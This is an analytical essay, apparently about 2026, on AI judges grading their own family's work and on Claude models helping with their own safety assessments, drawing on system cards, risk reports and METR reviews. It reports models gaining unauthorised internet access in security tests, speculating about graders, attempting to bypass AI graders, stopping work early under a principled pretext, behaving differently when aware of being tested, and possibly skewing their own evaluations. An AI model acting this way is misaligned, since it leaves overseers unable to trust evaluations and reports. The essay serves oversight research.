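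An ideal method would change every vote in the first column of figures and none in the other two. The averaging method corrected nearly all the unjustified votes, but largely by making the judge vote against its own summaries, including the good ones. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many but did much less damage. A written warning about self-preference corrected none. The experiment covered one small judge and one task, and didn't test whether steering helps with self-attribution bias.

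Choosing a judge from a different family is the only remedy here that directly addresses correlated error, and it works only as far as the families differ. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, panels drawn from several families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A developer can choose a judge better by measuring how many of the author's mistakes it repeats than by looking at which company made it. By the formula above, an unrelated judge with a 15% error rate and independent mistakes would repeat 15% of the author's errors, far fewer than a copy with a 10% error rate and a κ of 0.5.

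But using a judge from a different model family also brings back the problem of informed oversight, because an outside judge can read the author's transcript but can't draw on knowledge in the author's weights that the transcript leaves out. Developers could use both kinds of judge. A copy of the author, in a fresh context with the full record, could look for information the author had but didn't report, such as the 19 other analyses. A model that makes different errors could then check whether the reported analysis is sound. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would still miss anything that the copy doesn't report and the outside judge can't find.

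## Models that help to assess themselves before release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses something like both kinds of judge. A Claude model with access to Anthropic's internal discussions reviews the company's draft safety assessments, and METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines some of the conclusions. Claude models also help maintain and grade the tests. Anthropic describes these practices in the *system cards* it publishes with major models and in periodic Risk Reports covering all its models. These documents don't show how common the practices are at other companies.

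### A model that repaired its own tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used the model to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says that staff used it extensively for the debugging, under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own abilities were measured.

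A model that helps to assess itself creates a causal loop, because it can change the process that judges it. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, but needs more than an hour for 20 of those 50. If it deals with stalled runs in its own evaluation by ending every run after an hour, its measured success rate falls from 50% to 30%. This can happen without the model intending it, and a better grader wouldn't detect the problem, since the task really is unfinished in every run recorded as a failure.

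Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker because it rests partly on test results. If Opus 4.6 had worked on the software used to run those tests, the results are reassuring only if it did that work honestly. Evidence from software the model never touched doesn't have this weakness. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model.

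Anthropic relied mainly on human judgment for one important decision, whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level above which the company could no longer easily rule this out, so it surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it might with powerful enough supporting software. A bug in the test software can't corrupt a survey, but 16 opinions from inside the company are weak evidence.

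Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that the model cannot undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. That reason will weaken as models improve.

Developers could break this loop by keeping a model away from the code that tests it. If that is too slow, they could run the old and new versions of that code on an earlier model whose scores they know, which might reveal the effect of the one-hour limit. Human approval of each change helps less than it seems to, because teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand, as Anthropic warns. Having a copy of the model approve the changes would add the problem of identity to the problem of cause.

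### Claude grading Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and more than a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours spread over 100,000 transcripts would allow 3.6 seconds for each. Experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and AI graders from the Claude family do much of the remaining work. Because the grader and the model it grades belong to the same family, the grader may miss misconduct that the model didn't recognise either.

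A large search of Anthropic's records shows how hard it is to tell whether such a grader misses much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff discovered the missed set in August while gathering material for METR.

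Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a reviewer with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would find all four 41% of the time. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the review would catch other kinds. Planting varied examples of misconduct among the transcripts would measure the miss rate better, as would having people read a random sample of what Claude had cleared.

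Graders can also influence what models learn. According to Anthropic, the most concerning trend in training Opus 4.8 was the model's increasing speculation about how a grader would assess its work. This may mean that the model prioritised appearing to succeed over succeeding, although Anthropic saw no resulting increase in unwanted behaviour. Monitoring also found very rare attempts to bypass AI graders. To make the final assessment more reliable, Anthropic avoids using the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios in training and testing. This weakens the training loop because a model can't simply learn the test during training.

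An unrelated grader wouldn't help if the model being graded behaves differently when tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) raises this problem with the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found internal evidence that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The objection is that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A grader could be right about every transcript and still leave people with a false picture of what the model does outside tests.

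### What an authorship label can reveal

Anthropic also tests Claude for self-preference by having it rate transcripts with and without a statement that Claude wrote them. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the statement reportedly changed that model's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

In this comparison, the judge reads the same transcript both times, so differences in quality can't explain a change in the rating. A small change is evidence that merely telling the judge that Claude is the author doesn't make the judge much more lenient on average.

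Finding no difference between ratings given with and without the label isn't evidence that the ratings are fair. Suppose the judge recognises Claude's style and rates every Claude transcript one point too high, with or without the label. The difference is then zero. The same happens if the judge overlooks a fault because it would have made the same mistake. The test therefore can't detect correlated error, or any self-preference that doesn't depend on the label.

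An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose 2% of transcripts contain grave misconduct, which the judge rates 9 out of 10 for severity without a label and 0 when a label says Claude was responsible. If the other ratings stay the same, the average changes by only 0.18 points, even though the judge misses every grave case. This is a hypothetical worst case, but Khullar and colleagues saw some ratings fall just as far. That bias came from the work's position in the conversation rather than from a label, so a judge with the same bias could still pass Anthropic's test.

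A more informative test would give the same transcripts, some with planted misconduct, to Claude, other companies' models and human judges, and report how much of the misconduct each missed. Anthropic has at least continued to look for bias. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a section on self-recognition bias. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a section on self-serving bias in the November card.

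### A Claude model that reviews the assessment

The reviewer for Opus 4.8 was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to many internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct other agents to help. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented the state of the internal investigations or left out important concerns.

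Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements, but suggested three changes:

1. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders didn't affect its outward behaviour. The draft should say more clearly that no test looked specifically for *training-gaming*, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to do well in training.
2. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft should connect users' reports of this pattern with evidence from inside the network that the model was aware of taking a shortcut.
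3. Staff should confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training also applied to the released version.

Anthropic published the review, called it broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming.

The first suggestion identifies a gap in the argument, and the second draws on details that an outside reader might not have known. The review therefore has some of the intended advantages of informed oversight. But the reviewer was comparing the draft with what staff had already discussed. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed a fault in Opus 4.8, it would be missing from both the draft and the discussions. The review therefore mainly checks whether the company reported its findings candidly, and is a much weaker check on whether they were right.

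Past reviews can also bias new ones. When Claude had no instruction to avoid past reviews, it found its review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and produced a very similar one. Anthropic told the reviewer not to look at previous reviews, but blocking access to them would be safer.

In the August Risk Report, the reviewer was even closer to its subject. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 in its section on misalignment, and an instance of Mythos 5 reviewed that section. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. Mythos 5 called the section candid and largely faithful, but made these criticisms:

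- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into it.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said more detail on the first two would have been worthwhile if there had been more time, and published the report anyway.

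The leaked evaluations create the training loop that separate tests are supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly worries that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to influence the measurement. Replacing the leaked tests with new ones in later assessments would break this loop, but changing the reviewer would not.

Neither review involved a content loop, because the draft didn't yet include the reviewer's verdict. There would be a loop if the reviewer had to certify the finished document, since that would include its own verdict.

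These criticisms show that a Claude reviewer doesn't approve everything. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. The company could test the reviewer by leaving a known problem out of a draft and checking whether the reviewer notices the omission. It could also give a model from another company the same access, although that would mean sharing confidential discussions. The September card also contains a review by Claude.

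### How independent the outside assessor is

METR doesn't share Claude's weights, so it could break the loop in which Claude helps to assess itself, but only as far as METR has its own evidence and can report what it finds. Its three assessments of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 differed in both respects. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) followed in November.

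| Month | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, with a few tests of METR's own | It could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| October | Anthropic's internal version of the August Risk Report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| November | Extensive access to non-public information | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

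In September, most of METR's evidence came through the company it was assessing. If a Claude model had introduced an error into the benchmark software, that error could have affected METR's assessment. METR's own tests offered some protection, but it had only ten working days of access to run them.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside judge with only the public version would probably have been too favourable.

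Their main reason depends on knowing what the models can do in secret. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of its other safety claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing side tasks without detection. The company treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

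Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which is also the aim of informed oversight. It adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

METR had greater access for the November assessment. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times in Anthropic's AI research, possibly as much as three times. Anthropic still decided for itself that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, which the company said were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could trace its verdict to evidence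 it had seen, but readers had to take much of that evidence on trust.
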